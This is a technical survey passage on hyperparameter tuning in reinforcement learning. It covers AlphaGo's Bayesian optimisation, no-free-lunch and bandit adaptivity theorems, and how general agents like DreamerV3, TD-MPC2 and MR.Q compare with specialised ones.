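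Continual learning research outside reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tuned image-classification methods on one dataset and tested them on another with the same number of tasks. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods failed to match their published performance.

### When one target is all that matters

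These objections don't apply to someone who only wants the best solution to one fixed problem. Vandergrift and colleagues distinguish researchers who use a simulator as a stand-in for the real world from those who want to solve the simulator itself. An engineer who needs a good controller for a simulated plant design, or a team that wants the strongest possible Go player, can reset the simulator, run hundreds of copies and discard every failure. For them, only the quality of the best policy and the total computation matter, and tuning is ordinary engineering.

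One example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It combined neural networks that suggest moves and judge positions with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations before each move. The search had its own settings, such as how readily to explore unlikely moves. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team tuned them.

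At first they varied one setting at a time and played 1,000 games for each value. With 400 graphics processors, each value took 6.7 hours, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days. They switched to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose promising settings to try next. This needed only 50 games per candidate. A win rate from 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to judge a candidate on those games alone, but the model combines the results of all the candidates.

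Each new version of AlphaGo played against a copy of itself with the old settings, so its win rate started at 50%. Tuning the search settings raised this to 63.2% for one version and 64.4% for another. Tuning how AlphaGo divided its thinking time between moves gave it a 66.5% win rate against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move. With the tuned schedule, AlphaGo spent the most time around move 150, close to where its games against itself were usually decided. These gains were measured in self-play, so they don't show how much the tuning helped against a human.

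Some benefits of tuning AlphaGo outlasted the settings themselves. When the team moved AlphaGo to new chips, the best values changed and they had to tune it again. But tuning also kept giving more weight to the network's evaluation of a position and less to roll-outs, which are quick simulated games played to the end. This eventually led the team to drop roll-outs.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo's successors needed less and less adaptation to Go. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself, without roll-outs. It still relied on the board's symmetry under rotation and reflection, and its designers tuned its search by Bayesian optimisation.

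*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped the rotations and reflections because chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) don't have those symmetries. AlphaZero used the same network design and hyperparameters for chess, shogi and Go, except for the exploration noise, which depended on the typical number of legal moves. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to the chess program Stockfish and 8 to the shogi program Elmo. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40, so giving up Go-specific knowledge did not make it weaker at Go.

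AlphaZero still relied on tuning. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, it reused the hyperparameters that Bayesian optimisation had found for AlphaGo Zero, so a search on one game helped with three. Silver and colleagues did not report a version tuned for chess, so it is unclear how much strength AlphaZero lost there by using shared settings.

AlphaZero also kept other game-specific parts. It trained a separate network for each game, with inputs and outputs designed around the rules, and its search used a perfect simulator of the game. MuZero replaced that simulator with a learned model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, list three things that the search no longer takes from the rules: which position follows a move, which moves are legal later in the search, and when the game is over. MuZero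 matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record on 57 Atari games. Its settings still differed between the board games and Atari:

| Setting | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per search | 800 | 50 |
| Positions per training batch | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.997 |
| Error measure for values | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Input | Last 8 positions (100 in chess) | Last 32 frames and actions |
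| Stored experience | 1 million games | 125,000 sequences of 200 moves |

Some of these differences matter little. Schrittwieser and colleagues chose 50 simulations for Atari mainly to save time, and found that MuZero wasn't very sensitive to the number. Other differences follow from the games, such as the long history of positions a chess program needs to recognise certain draws.

One way to avoid tuning a setting is to remove it, as MuZero does with score ranges. Its search formula needs values between 0 and 1, but Atari scores have no common limit. MuZero rescales its values using the lowest and highest it has found so far in the current search, so nobody has to enter the highest possible score for each game.

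### A rule for practitioners

Whether to tune depends on three things: how much better the tuned agent will be, what a trial costs, and how often somebody will use the result. Let G be the expected gain each time the agent is used, N the number of uses before the task or the hardware changes, T the number of trials and C the cost of one trial, with G and C in the same unit. Tuning is worth it if

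N × G > T × C

Suppose better settings would save $2 of electricity a day on one machine, and finding them takes 50 trials. In a simulator that costs $10 a trial, the search costs $500 and pays for itself in 250 days. If each trial instead takes a day on the real machine and costs $200 in lost output, the search costs $10,000 and takes more than 13 years to pay off. If 100 identical machines used the settings, even that search would pay off in 50 days.

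G is the hardest term to estimate. It should be the gain over the best settings available without a search, such as defaults that worked on similar tasks. It should also be measured in new runs, because the winner's score in the search usually overstates its performance, and under conditions that match actual use. An agent that will run for a year, for example, needs a test that continues past the tuning period. The gain per trial shrinks as the search goes on, so it makes sense to apply the rule again after each batch of trials and stop when the next batch is no longer worth running.

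Automated search aims to reduce T, while meta-training does a large amount of training once in the hope that many later tasks will benefit. Where a single bad trial could injure someone or destroy the equipment, C is too high for any realistic number of uses to justify. The remaining options are to tune in a simulator or on recorded data, or to use an algorithm that works acceptably with its default settings.

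## Can one algorithm be good at every task, in principle?

In the experiments so far, the best algorithm and settings varied with the task. This could be a weakness of current algorithms that better design would remove, or a limit on what any algorithm can do. Theorems about search methods and simple learning problems give a partial answer.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) studies search methods, which look for the best point of a function by trying points one at a time. The set of points X and the set of possible values Y are both finite. A problem is any function from X to Y, so there are |Y|^|X| problems. A search method uses the points tried so far and their values to pick a point it has not yet tried. Its score after m tries depends only on the sequence of m values found, and could be the highest of them, for example.

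For any two search methods a and b, any number of tries m and any sequence of values d,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

where P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a sees the sequence d on problem f. The sum gives every problem equal weight. Averaged over all problems, any two methods therefore see each sequence equally often and get the same score. This holds for methods that choose at random, and even for one that heads toward low values when the goal is to find high ones.

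Reinforcement learning fits this description loosely, with each policy or configuration as a point and its average return as the value. Returns are noisy, though, and an agent learns from every step of an episode, not just from the final score. The theorem also compares algorithms only by their number of tries and ignores computing time.

### Three points and two values

Suppose three points, A, B and C, each have a value of 0 or 1, and the goal is to find a 1. This gives 2³ = 8 possible problems. One method always tries A and then B. The other tries C first, then B if C is 1 or A if C is 0. The table shows the values each method gets in two tries.

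| Values of A, B, C | A, then B | C, then B or A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each method encounters each of the four possible sequences on exactly two problems, and each finds a 1 on six of the eight. The method that reacts to earlier results gains nothing by doing so, because those results give no information about the points it hasn't tried. After it finds that C is 1, four problems remain, and B is 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two.

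The tie can disappear if only some of the problems occur. If the values never fall from A to C, for example, the only possible problems are 0,0,0; 0,0,1; 0,1,1; and 1,1,1. The method that starts with C finds a 1 on its first try in three of these four problems, while the other method finds a 1 in only two, even with both tries. If the values never rise from A to C, starting with A is better.

A designer therefore has to know which kind of structure the problems have. Wolpert and Macready stress this point, and show that the methods tie again when averaged over every kind of structure the problems could have. Some restrictions on the problems also leave the tie in place. For example, if exactly one of the three points has the value 1, every method finds it within two tries on two of the three problems.

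### Why the theorem doesn't settle the practical question

Giving all problems equal weight is a strange assumption about the world. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. If all possible histories of its colour were equally likely, it would be just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

Almost every function in the theorem's average is a table of unrelated values with no pattern. One measure of pattern is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of bits. Fewer than one long string in 500,000 comes from a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems, in contrast, share a lot of structure, and that neural networks suit it well. In a control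 task, for example, pushing a joint slightly harder usually produces a slightly different movement. The JumpStart experiments also point to shared structure, since default settings taken from other tasks recovered half of the gain from full tuning.

Other no-free-lunch results don't rely on averaging over tasks. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) shows that every learner that predicts streams of bits fails on some streams where other learners succeed. If a learner predicts each bit by a fixed rule, we can build such a stream by always making the next bit the opposite of its prediction. The learner is then always wrong, while a learner that knows how the stream was built is always right. This rules out a universal learner, but that particular stream is unlikely to come up in practice.

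### Regret and unknown smoothness

Results from bandit theory are more useful here because they apply to families of tasks that share some structure. A bandit problem is a reinforcement learning problem with only one state. In each round the agent picks an action and receives a noisy reward.

Suppose a company is looking for the best price for a new product, and each price is a number x between 0 and 1. The average profit f(x) also lies between 0 and 1, and nobody knows the function f in advance. Regret is the profit lost by not charging the best price in every round:

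R_T = T × M − [f(x₁) + … + f(x_T)]

Here T is the number of rounds, M is the highest value of f, and x₁ to x_T are the prices the agent chose. Regret counts every poor choice the agent makes while it learns, whereas a test of the final policy doesn't.

There are infinitely many prices, so the agent can't learn much unless nearby prices give similar profits. The usual assumption is that near a best price x*, profit drops by at most L|x* − x|^α. With L = 1, moving 0.01 away from the best price lowers profit by at most 0.01 if α = 1, but by up to 0.1 if α = 1/2, so the peak can be much sharper. A larger α means a smoother function.

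A simple algorithm divides the prices into K equal bins and treats each bin as one action. Even the best bin is a little off, which costs up to about T × K^(−α), and finding the best bin costs about √(KT). These are the totals for a million rounds, ignoring constants:

| Task | 100 bins | 1,000 bins |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth (α = 1) | 20,000 | 32,600 |
| Rough (α = 1/2) | 110,000 | 63,200 |

The number of bins, K, is a hyperparameter, and its best value depends on the task. If the designer knows the task's smoothness, α, and sets K accordingly, the regret grows in proportion to T^((α+1)/(2α+1)). No algorithm can achieve a slower growth rate on the worst task with that smoothness.

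Locatelli and Carpentier (2018), in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits*, proved that no single algorithm can do as well at every smoothness as one tuned to that smoothness. Besides the smoothness condition, they assume that the noise is not heavy-tailed and that the set of actions within Δ of the best has size at most BΔ^β, for some constants B and β. Locatelli (2021), in *On Adaptivity in Active Sequential Learning*, works through an example with β = 1. An algorithm that knows the task is smooth (α = 1) can have regret of order √T over T rounds, and one that knows it is rough (α = 1/2) can have regret of order T^(2/3). But any algorithm that achieves √T on all the smooth tasks must have regret of at least order T^(3/4) on some rough one. Ignoring constants, this is about 31,600 over a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for the algorithm that knows α, and the ratio grows with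 T.

The proof compares tasks that look almost identical. One has a broad, gentle peak, and each of the others adds a slightly higher, narrow spike in one of many small regions. An algorithm with low regret on the task without a spike can't search all these regions thoroughly, because every visit gives up some reward. It must neglect at least one region, and if the spike is there, the algorithm will probably miss it and lose a little reward in most rounds.

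### The best remaining compromises

Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, worked out what an algorithm can achieve without knowing the smoothness. Hadiji's algorithm starts with a short phase and many narrow bins. Each later phase is twice as long and has half as many bins. In these later phases, the algorithm can also replay a random action from an earlier phase, so it doesn't lose what it found with the narrow bins when it moves to wider ones.

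The algorithm doesn't need to be given α, but it does need a value for m between 1/2 and 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret grows as T to the power max(m, 1 − mα/(α+1)). The table compares these exponents with those of an algorithm tuned to each α.

| Smoothness α | Tuned to this α | m = 2/3 | m = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
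| 4 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

With m = 2/3, the algorithm matches the tuned one at α = 1 and does worse everywhere else. With m = 1/2, it does worse than the tuned one in every row, but better than with m = 2/3 on very smooth tasks. Hadiji proved that no algorithm can improve on either column at one smoothness without doing worse at another. So an algorithm that isn't given the smoothness still has a setting that determines which tasks it does best on.

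The tuned algorithm keeps its advantage only if its designer uses the right α. If the designer sets the number of bins for α = 1 but the task has α = 1/2, the guaranteed exponent is 0.83, which is worse than the 0.78 of Hadiji's algorithm with m = 2/3.

Other unknowns cause the same trouble. One is how many actions are tied for best. With 100 actions, *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) puts the regret of a near-optimal algorithm at about 9.9√T if one action is best and 1.5√T if 25 are, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also proves that an algorithm can't be near-optimal for two different numbers of best actions unless both are a sizeable share of the total. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) has a similar result for rewards that depend linearly on an action's features. In contextual bandits, where the agent sees some information before each choice, *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual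 Bandits* (2019) gives an example in which regret must grow at least as fast as T^0.6183 if the smoothness is unknown, compared with T^0.5 if it is known.

### Unknowns that cost little

Locatelli and Carpentier also found cases where an algorithm can adapt with little loss in performance. If only the quality of a final recommendation matters, the agent can split its rounds among several copies of an algorithm, each set for a different smoothness, and use the best one. The result is worse by only a logarithmic factor. This is a hyperparameter search, and it works because poor trials carry no penalty, as in a simulator. The loss is also small if the agent is given the highest possible average reward, because it can then estimate each copy's regret and give more rounds to the copy with the least regret.

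An agent's ability to adapt also depends on how often it gets feedback. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (Jiang and Ma, 2025) studies a contextual bandit with two actions, where the agent doesn't know how often the two have nearly the same reward. If it gets feedback after every round, it can adapt with no loss in performance. If feedback comes in a few batches, as in many clinical trials, the loss grows as a power of T, the number of rounds. The number of batches needed to avoid this grows only as log log T.

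Some of the same questions arise for the learning rate. *The Price of Adaptivity in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon and Hinder, 2024) studies methods that minimise a bowl-shaped function using noisy gradients. The best learning rate depends on how far the starting point is from the solution and how large the gradients are. The paper defines the price of adaptivity as the largest ratio between the error of an algorithm that lacks this information and the best error possible with it.

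If the distance is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 but the algorithm knows a limit on the gradients, its worst-case error grows by a factor of order √log 1,000, or about 2.6. If both are uncertain by a factor of 1,000 and the gradients occasionally take extreme values, the error grows by a factor of order 1,000 in runs of at least a million steps. The extreme gradients can be so rare that the algorithm never sees one, so it cannot tell two very different problems apart. Attia and Koren (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *How Free is Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization?*, but identify kinds of noise for which an algorithm can do without these settings.

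Adapting is much easier when only the scale is unknown. *The Cost of Adaptivity* (Shihab and Habib, 2026) shows that not knowing the size of the gradients worsens performance by only a constant factor when the algorithm knows the region it has to search. Some algorithms don't need to know the scale because they make the same choices when every loss is multiplied by the same number. MuZero uses a similar idea when it rescales values. Training a deep network isn't a bowl-shaped problem, so none of these figures applies to it directly.

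### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic about general methods. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that methods able to use more and more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and Go programs later improved greatly through search and self-play. Statistical methods overtook hand-built ones in speech recognition, and deep learning did the same in computer vision. Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but that progress then levels off. He recommends building in only "meta-methods", such as search and learning, that can discover the structure of a problem.

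This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, because Sutton's examples are all problems that people care about and have plenty of structure to discover. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling up keeps outperforming other approaches but asks how wide the range of such problems is.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that people still do the design work, but in different parts of the process. Convolutional networks, the standard example of learning from images, work well because people designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. People also choose the network, the training procedure and the data. Brooks argues that a fair comparison has to count all the resources a solution uses, including human effort and electricity.

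The agents from AlphaGo to MuZero support parts of both Sutton's and Brooks's arguments. They needed less and less knowledge of the games, as Sutton would expect, but AlphaZero still relied on settings found by a search on Go. Brooks is right to count the resources such searches use. But the searches don't weaken Sutton's main claim, because an automated search over settings also replaces human judgement with computation.

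*The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) argues that in speech recognition, the score researchers try to raise is close to what they want, but a higher score may teach them little when the goal is as vague as "solving intelligence". The passage appears in *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

### General methods and general configurations

A learning method can be general even if no single configuration of it is. Dividing the prices into bins and learning which bin is best works however smoothly reward varies with price, but 100 bins is a good choice only for some tasks. Sutton's essay is about methods, whereas DQN's results on 49 Atari games, all played with the same settings, are evidence about one configuration on one family of tasks.

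In theory, a single configuration can do well on a restricted family of tasks, though it usually performs somewhat worse than a specialist. The gap can be small if the tasks differ mainly in scale, but it can grow with the length of the run if they differ in how much exploration they need. Meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks from one family, also depends on restricting the tasks in this way.

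Most of these bounds describe the worst task in a family, so the average penalty on a benchmark may be much smaller, and only experiments can measure it. "Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning", which introduced MR.Q, uses the phrase "no free lunch" for a pattern in its benchmark scores. That pattern doesn't follow from Wolpert and Macready's theorem.

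## How do agents with one fixed configuration compare with specialised ones?

In theory, a single configuration can do well if the tasks share enough structure, and three agents are the main tests of this in practice. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, and *Nature* published a later version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in 2025. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) introduced the agent of the same name, and Fujimoto and colleagues introduced MR.Q in 2025. Each group ran one set of hyperparameters on dozens of tasks and compared the results with agents that other researchers had built or tuned for a single benchmark.

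All three agents have many hyperparameters, but they need less tuning because they use their own data to calculate some quantities that researchers previously set by hand for each task.

### Reward size

Record scores in Atari range from 10 on Surround to 89 million on Video Pinball. If a network starts by predicting 0 in both games, its squared-error loss is nearly 80 trillion times as large on Video Pinball, so no single learning rate suits both. Rainbow avoids the problem by clipping rewards, but this gives large and small bonuses the same value.

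DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

| x | symlog(x) |
|---|---|
| −100 | −4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 6.2 |
| 89,000,000 | 18.3 |

Small numbers hardly change, and all numbers keep their order. In the example, the squared error on Video Pinball is now only about 58 times the error on Surround. The agent applies the inverse function, symexp, to read out a prediction.

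Symlog has a weakness when the target is random. Suppose an action earns 0 half the time and 1,000 the other half, so its average reward is 500. A network trained with squared error on the symlog values learns the average of 0 and 6.9, which converts back to about 31. DreamerV3 therefore uses this loss to reconstruct lists of sensor readings, but predicts rewards and returns with two-hot encoding.

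The network assigns probabilities to 255 fixed values, or bins, which are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. The training target puts all its probability on the two bins on either side of the true number. If the true number were 500 and those bins were 402 and 1,096, the target would put about 86% on 402 and 14% on 1,096, which makes the weighted average 500. The loss compares only probabilities, so a huge true number doesn't cause a huge change in the network's weights. In the random example, the probabilities also average out to the correct prediction of 500.

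TD-MPC2 uses a similar method with 101 bins for rewards and values. MR.Q uses 65 bins for rewards only and divides its value targets by the average absolute reward in its stored experience.

### Sparse rewards

PPO and many other agents get a bonus for random behaviour. If a task's rewards are 100 times larger, that bonus matters 100 times less, so the researcher has to retune its weight.

When DreamerV3 updates its policy, it divides returns by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, smoothed over time. A task with returns from 0 to 2,000 and one with returns from 0 to 20 both end up with a range of about 1, so the same entropy bonus weight of 0.0003 can work for both. Using percentiles keeps a few exceptional episodes from setting the scale.

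Returns are divided by max(1, S), and the lower limit of 1 matters when rewards are sparse. An agent that has found no rewards predicts returns near zero, and the differences between them are mostly errors. Dividing by a tiny S would magnify those errors, and the agent would start to act on them. With the limit, the errors stay small, so the bonus outweighs them and the agent keeps exploring.

Sparse rewards also give the networks little to learn from. All three agents train some of their networks to predict what will happen next, which provides a training signal at every step, even when the reward is zero.

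### Observations and actions

A camera image and a list of joint angles need different networks, so the three agents use a different encoder for each. Both encoders produce a vector in the same format, so the networks that choose actions and estimate values can stay the same. DreamerV3 also has a decoder, which depends on the observation type because it reconstructs the observation. DreamerV3 applies symlog to sensor readings so that one very large reading doesn't dominate the input.

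MR.Q combines the state and the action into one vector of 512 numbers. Its value network takes only this vector as input, so the same network works for a joystick and a robot arm. MR.Q encodes a joystick move as a list with a 1 for the chosen move and 0 for the others. Gradients can't pass through a discrete choice like this, so the policy trains with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax.

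DreamerV3 can handle both discrete and continuous actions because its policy update needs only the probability of the chosen action, which can be computed for either kind. TD-MPC2 works only with continuous actions, and Hansen and colleagues left the extension to discrete actions, such as joystick moves, as an open problem.

### DreamerV3

DreamerV3 trains its policy inside a learned world model. While it plays and stores its experience, it repeats two kinds of training:

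1. It trains the world model on stored sequences. An encoder turns each observation into a compact code, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts the next code from earlier codes and actions. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The decoder's reconstruction forces the code to keep the relevant information.
2. It trains an actor and a critic on imagined experience. Starting from stored situations, the actor takes 15 steps inside the world model. The critic estimates the rewards after that.

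When it acts in the real environment, the agent uses the actor directly and does not search ahead.

Earlier versions of DreamerV3's world model needed a different setting for each kind of image. One part of the loss pulls the codes toward the model's own forecasts, which makes them easier to predict. A strong pull helps to remove irrelevant detail in a detailed 3D world, but in a simple game, where a single pixel may be the ball, it could remove the ball. DreamerV3 uses a weak pull and switches it off when the codes and the forecasts are within 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) of each other.

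Hafner and colleagues tested the agent on more than 150 tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Environment steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 200 million | Beat MuZero and Rainbow |
| ProcGen | 16 | 50 million | Matched PPG, a tuned specialist |
| DMLab (3D mazes and puzzles) | 30 | 100 million | Beat specialists that had trained for 1 billion steps |
| Atari, short runs | 26 | 400,000 | Beat SimPLe and others, but not EfficientZero |
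| Control from joint readings | 18 | 500,000 | Beat three specialists |
| Control from images | 20 | 1 million | Beat DrQ-v2 and CURL |
| BSuite (small diagnostic tasks) | 23 | varies | Beat Boot DQN |
| Minecraft | 1 | 100 million | First to find diamonds without human data or a curriculum |

These are averages over each benchmark, and specialised agents still scored higher on many individual tasks. On the Atari game Alien, MuZero scored 56,835 and DreamerV3 scored 10,977. On Beam Rider, MuZero scored 201,154 and DreamerV3 scored 37,073. DreamerV3 did better on Chopper Command, scoring 802,698 to MuZero's 8,945.

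In Minecraft, agents earned one point for each of 12 milestones, from collecting a log to finding a diamond. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, and none of the three baselines (PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA) did. Average returns were 9.1 for DreamerV3, 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. Each DreamerV3 agent trained for nine days on one graphics processor, whereas an earlier agent, VPT, needed recordings of human players and nine days on 720 processors. Even by the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only about 0.4% of episodes.

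Hafner and colleagues removed the normalising techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made no difference on others, as one would expect if each replaces a setting that only some tasks need.

### TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 also learns a world model, but has no decoder. Its encoder turns an observation into a vector of 512 numbers. Other networks predict the next vector, the reward, the value and a good action. Since the model doesn't have to reproduce the observation, it can leave out details that don't affect future rewards.

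The agent uses the model to plan before every action:

1. It samples 512 candidate sequences of three actions. The policy network proposes 24 of them, and the rest come from a normal distribution centred on the previous plan.
2. It scores each sequence by adding up the predicted rewards and the predicted value of the state at the end.
3. It moves the distribution toward the 64 best sequences and samples again, usually for six rounds.
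4. It carries out the first action and starts planning again.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 averaged 657 out of 1,000 on the DeepMind Control Suite with planning and 367 with its policy network alone.

The original TD-MPC needed different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of planning rounds on hard tasks, and its training diverged on some easy ones. TD-MPC2 prevents this divergence mainly by splitting the 512 numbers in its internal state vector into groups of eight and making the numbers in each group positive and add up to 1, so the vector can't grow without limit.

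Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 continuous-control tasks: 39 from the DeepMind Control Suite, 50 from Meta-World, 5 object-handling tasks from ManiSkill2 and 10 tasks with a simulated human hand from MyoSuite. With one set of hyperparameters and three seeds per task, it beat SAC, the original TD-MPC and DreamerV3 in all four domains. On Pick YCB, where a robot arm has to pick up any of 74 objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other agents learned nothing useful.

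SAC and TD-MPC used per-task settings on the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World, the two domains that had published settings, so the comparison there is a fair test of specialisation. The baselines had no such settings on ManiSkill2 and MyoSuite, and their scores might have improved with a search for better ones.

Hansen and colleagues also trained single networks to do 80 tasks, using 545 million recorded steps from 240 separate TD-MPC2 agents. The average score rose from 16 out of 100 with 1 million parameters to 71 with 317 million. These networks shared weights across tasks, whereas the agents on the 104 tasks shared only their settings and learned each task from scratch. Hansen and colleagues trained another network on 70 tasks and then on each of 10 new ones. After 20,000 steps on a new task, it scored about twice as high as an agent trained from scratch.

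### DreamerV3's devices in PPO

DreamerV3's normalising devices don't depend on a world model, so they might make other algorithms more general too. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added them to PPO and tested it on 57 Atari games and 35 DeepMind Control Suite tasks. The devices were symlog, two-hot encoding, percentile scaling and two smaller ones, which keep the critic close to an average of its past versions and mix 1% of random choice into the policy. The researchers ran PPO with all the devices, with each one alone, and with all but one.

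| Setting | PPO with all the devices, compared with plain PPO |
|---|---|
| Atari with clipped rewards | About the same |
| Atari with raw rewards | Much better, and close to PPO with clipping |
| DeepMind Control Suite | Worse |

Symlog had by far the largest effect. It helped PPO a lot on raw Atari rewards, but made it slightly worse when rewards were already on a convenient scale. Two-hot encoding of the critic's predictions seemed to hurt PPO even with symlog.

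Plain clipping was therefore hard to beat on Atari. The devices are useful when the size of the rewards isn't known in advance, but they can slightly reduce performance when the rewards have already been rescaled, as in the DeepMind Control Suite. This is consistent with the finding that percentile scaling raised PPO's sensitivity more than its tuned score.

A search for better settings for the modified PPO found no improvement, so bad tuning probably doesn't explain the result. The network might explain it, since DreamerV3 also differs from PPO in size and in having a world model, and two-hot encoding may suit a large critic better than a small one.

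### How MR.Q works

MR.Q trains an encoder on the same kind of predictions as a world model, but never uses them to plan or generate experience. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the main benefit of a world model is the representation it produces, and that an agent could get this benefit with much less computation.

The idea comes from a result about linear value functions. Suppose one number, z, describes a situation, the next reward is always 2z, and z halves at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent can find the value by adding up all the future rewards that this model predicts:

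2z + 0.9 × 2(0.5z) + 0.9² × 2(0.25z) + … = 2z / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 3.64z

A model-free agent would solve wz = 2z + 0.9 × w(0.5z) for the weight w, which also gives w ≈ 3.64. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the two methods also give the same result for vectors, and that the error in the value is small if the features predict the next reward and the next features accurately. An encoder that learns to make these predictions should therefore produce features that make the value easy to learn.

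MR.Q's encoder turns the state, and then the state and action together, into vectors. A single linear layer predicts the next state's vector, the reward and whether the episode ends. The encoder repeats this for five steps using its own predictions and adds up the losses:

encoder loss = sum over 5 steps of (1 × state loss + 0.1 × reward loss + 0.1 × ending loss)

The state loss is the squared difference between the predicted vector and the vector that a lagging copy of the encoder produces from the real next state. The reward loss uses two-hot encoding. The ending loss has zero weight until the agent has seen an episode end.

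In practice, features are never perfectly linear, so MR.Q uses an ordinary neural network to estimate the value from them. Its two critics learn as in TD3, but the target includes three steps of real rewards instead of one. The policy learns to choose actions with a high estimated value. Training the critics and the policy does not change the encoder, which learns only from its predictions.

### MR.Q on 118 environments

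The designers ran MR.Q with ten seeds on four benchmarks and compared it with general and specialised agents:

| Benchmark | Environments | MR.Q | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | PPO | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion (TD3 = 1) | 5 | 1.46 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.45 | TD7: 1.57 |
| DeepMind Control, joint readings (maximum 1,000) | 28 | 835 | 530 | 783 | 254 | TD7: 566 |
| DeepMind Control, images (maximum 1,000) | 28 | 602 | 463 | 492 | 110 | DrQ-v2: 510 |
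| Atari (human = 1) | 57 | 2.54 | 3.74 | – | −0.09 | Rainbow: 1.08 |

MR.Q led both DeepMind Control benchmarks and came second in the other two. TD7, a specialised successor to TD3, was slightly ahead in Gym, but with the same settings it scored far below MR.Q and TD-MPC2 in the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics simulator as Gym.

DreamerV3 had a clear lead on Atari, with a model about 40 times as large as MR.Q's. But it failed to learn the Dog and Humanoid tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. It scored between 4 and 22 on the four Dog tasks and between 0 and 5 on the three Humanoid tasks when learning from joint readings. MR.Q averaged 832 on the same Dog tasks and 577 on the Humanoid tasks. DreamerV3 did learn Gym's version of Humanoid, where it scored 4,217. No agent made real progress on the DeepMind Control version of Humanoid when learning from images.

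MR.Q's lead over TD-MPC2 on joint readings also depends on these tasks. On the other 21, TD-MPC2 averages 889 and MR.Q 873. MR.Q leads overall mainly because it scored twice as high on the Dog tasks. All agents trained for only 500,000 steps, whereas Hansen and colleagues had trained TD-MPC2 on the Dog and Humanoid tasks for 14 million simulator steps, or 7 million decisions. The comparison therefore measures how quickly the agents learn, and longer runs could narrow the gap.

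The Atari comparison also used short runs, of 10 million frames per game instead of the usual 200 million. Rainbow's settings come from the longer runs, so a retuned Rainbow might do better. PPO used a software library's default settings and scored below random play on average, so its result is weak evidence of what PPO can do on Atari.

### What a shared configuration costs MR.Q

Fujimoto and colleagues also changed one part of MR.Q at a time and measured the effect on each benchmark. The table gives the change in average normalised score, where 1,000 points in the DeepMind Control Suite count as 1.

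| Change to MR.Q | Gym | Control, joint readings | Control, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error reward loss instead of two-hot | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.79 |
| Predict one step ahead instead of five | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| One step of real rewards instead of three | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.70 |
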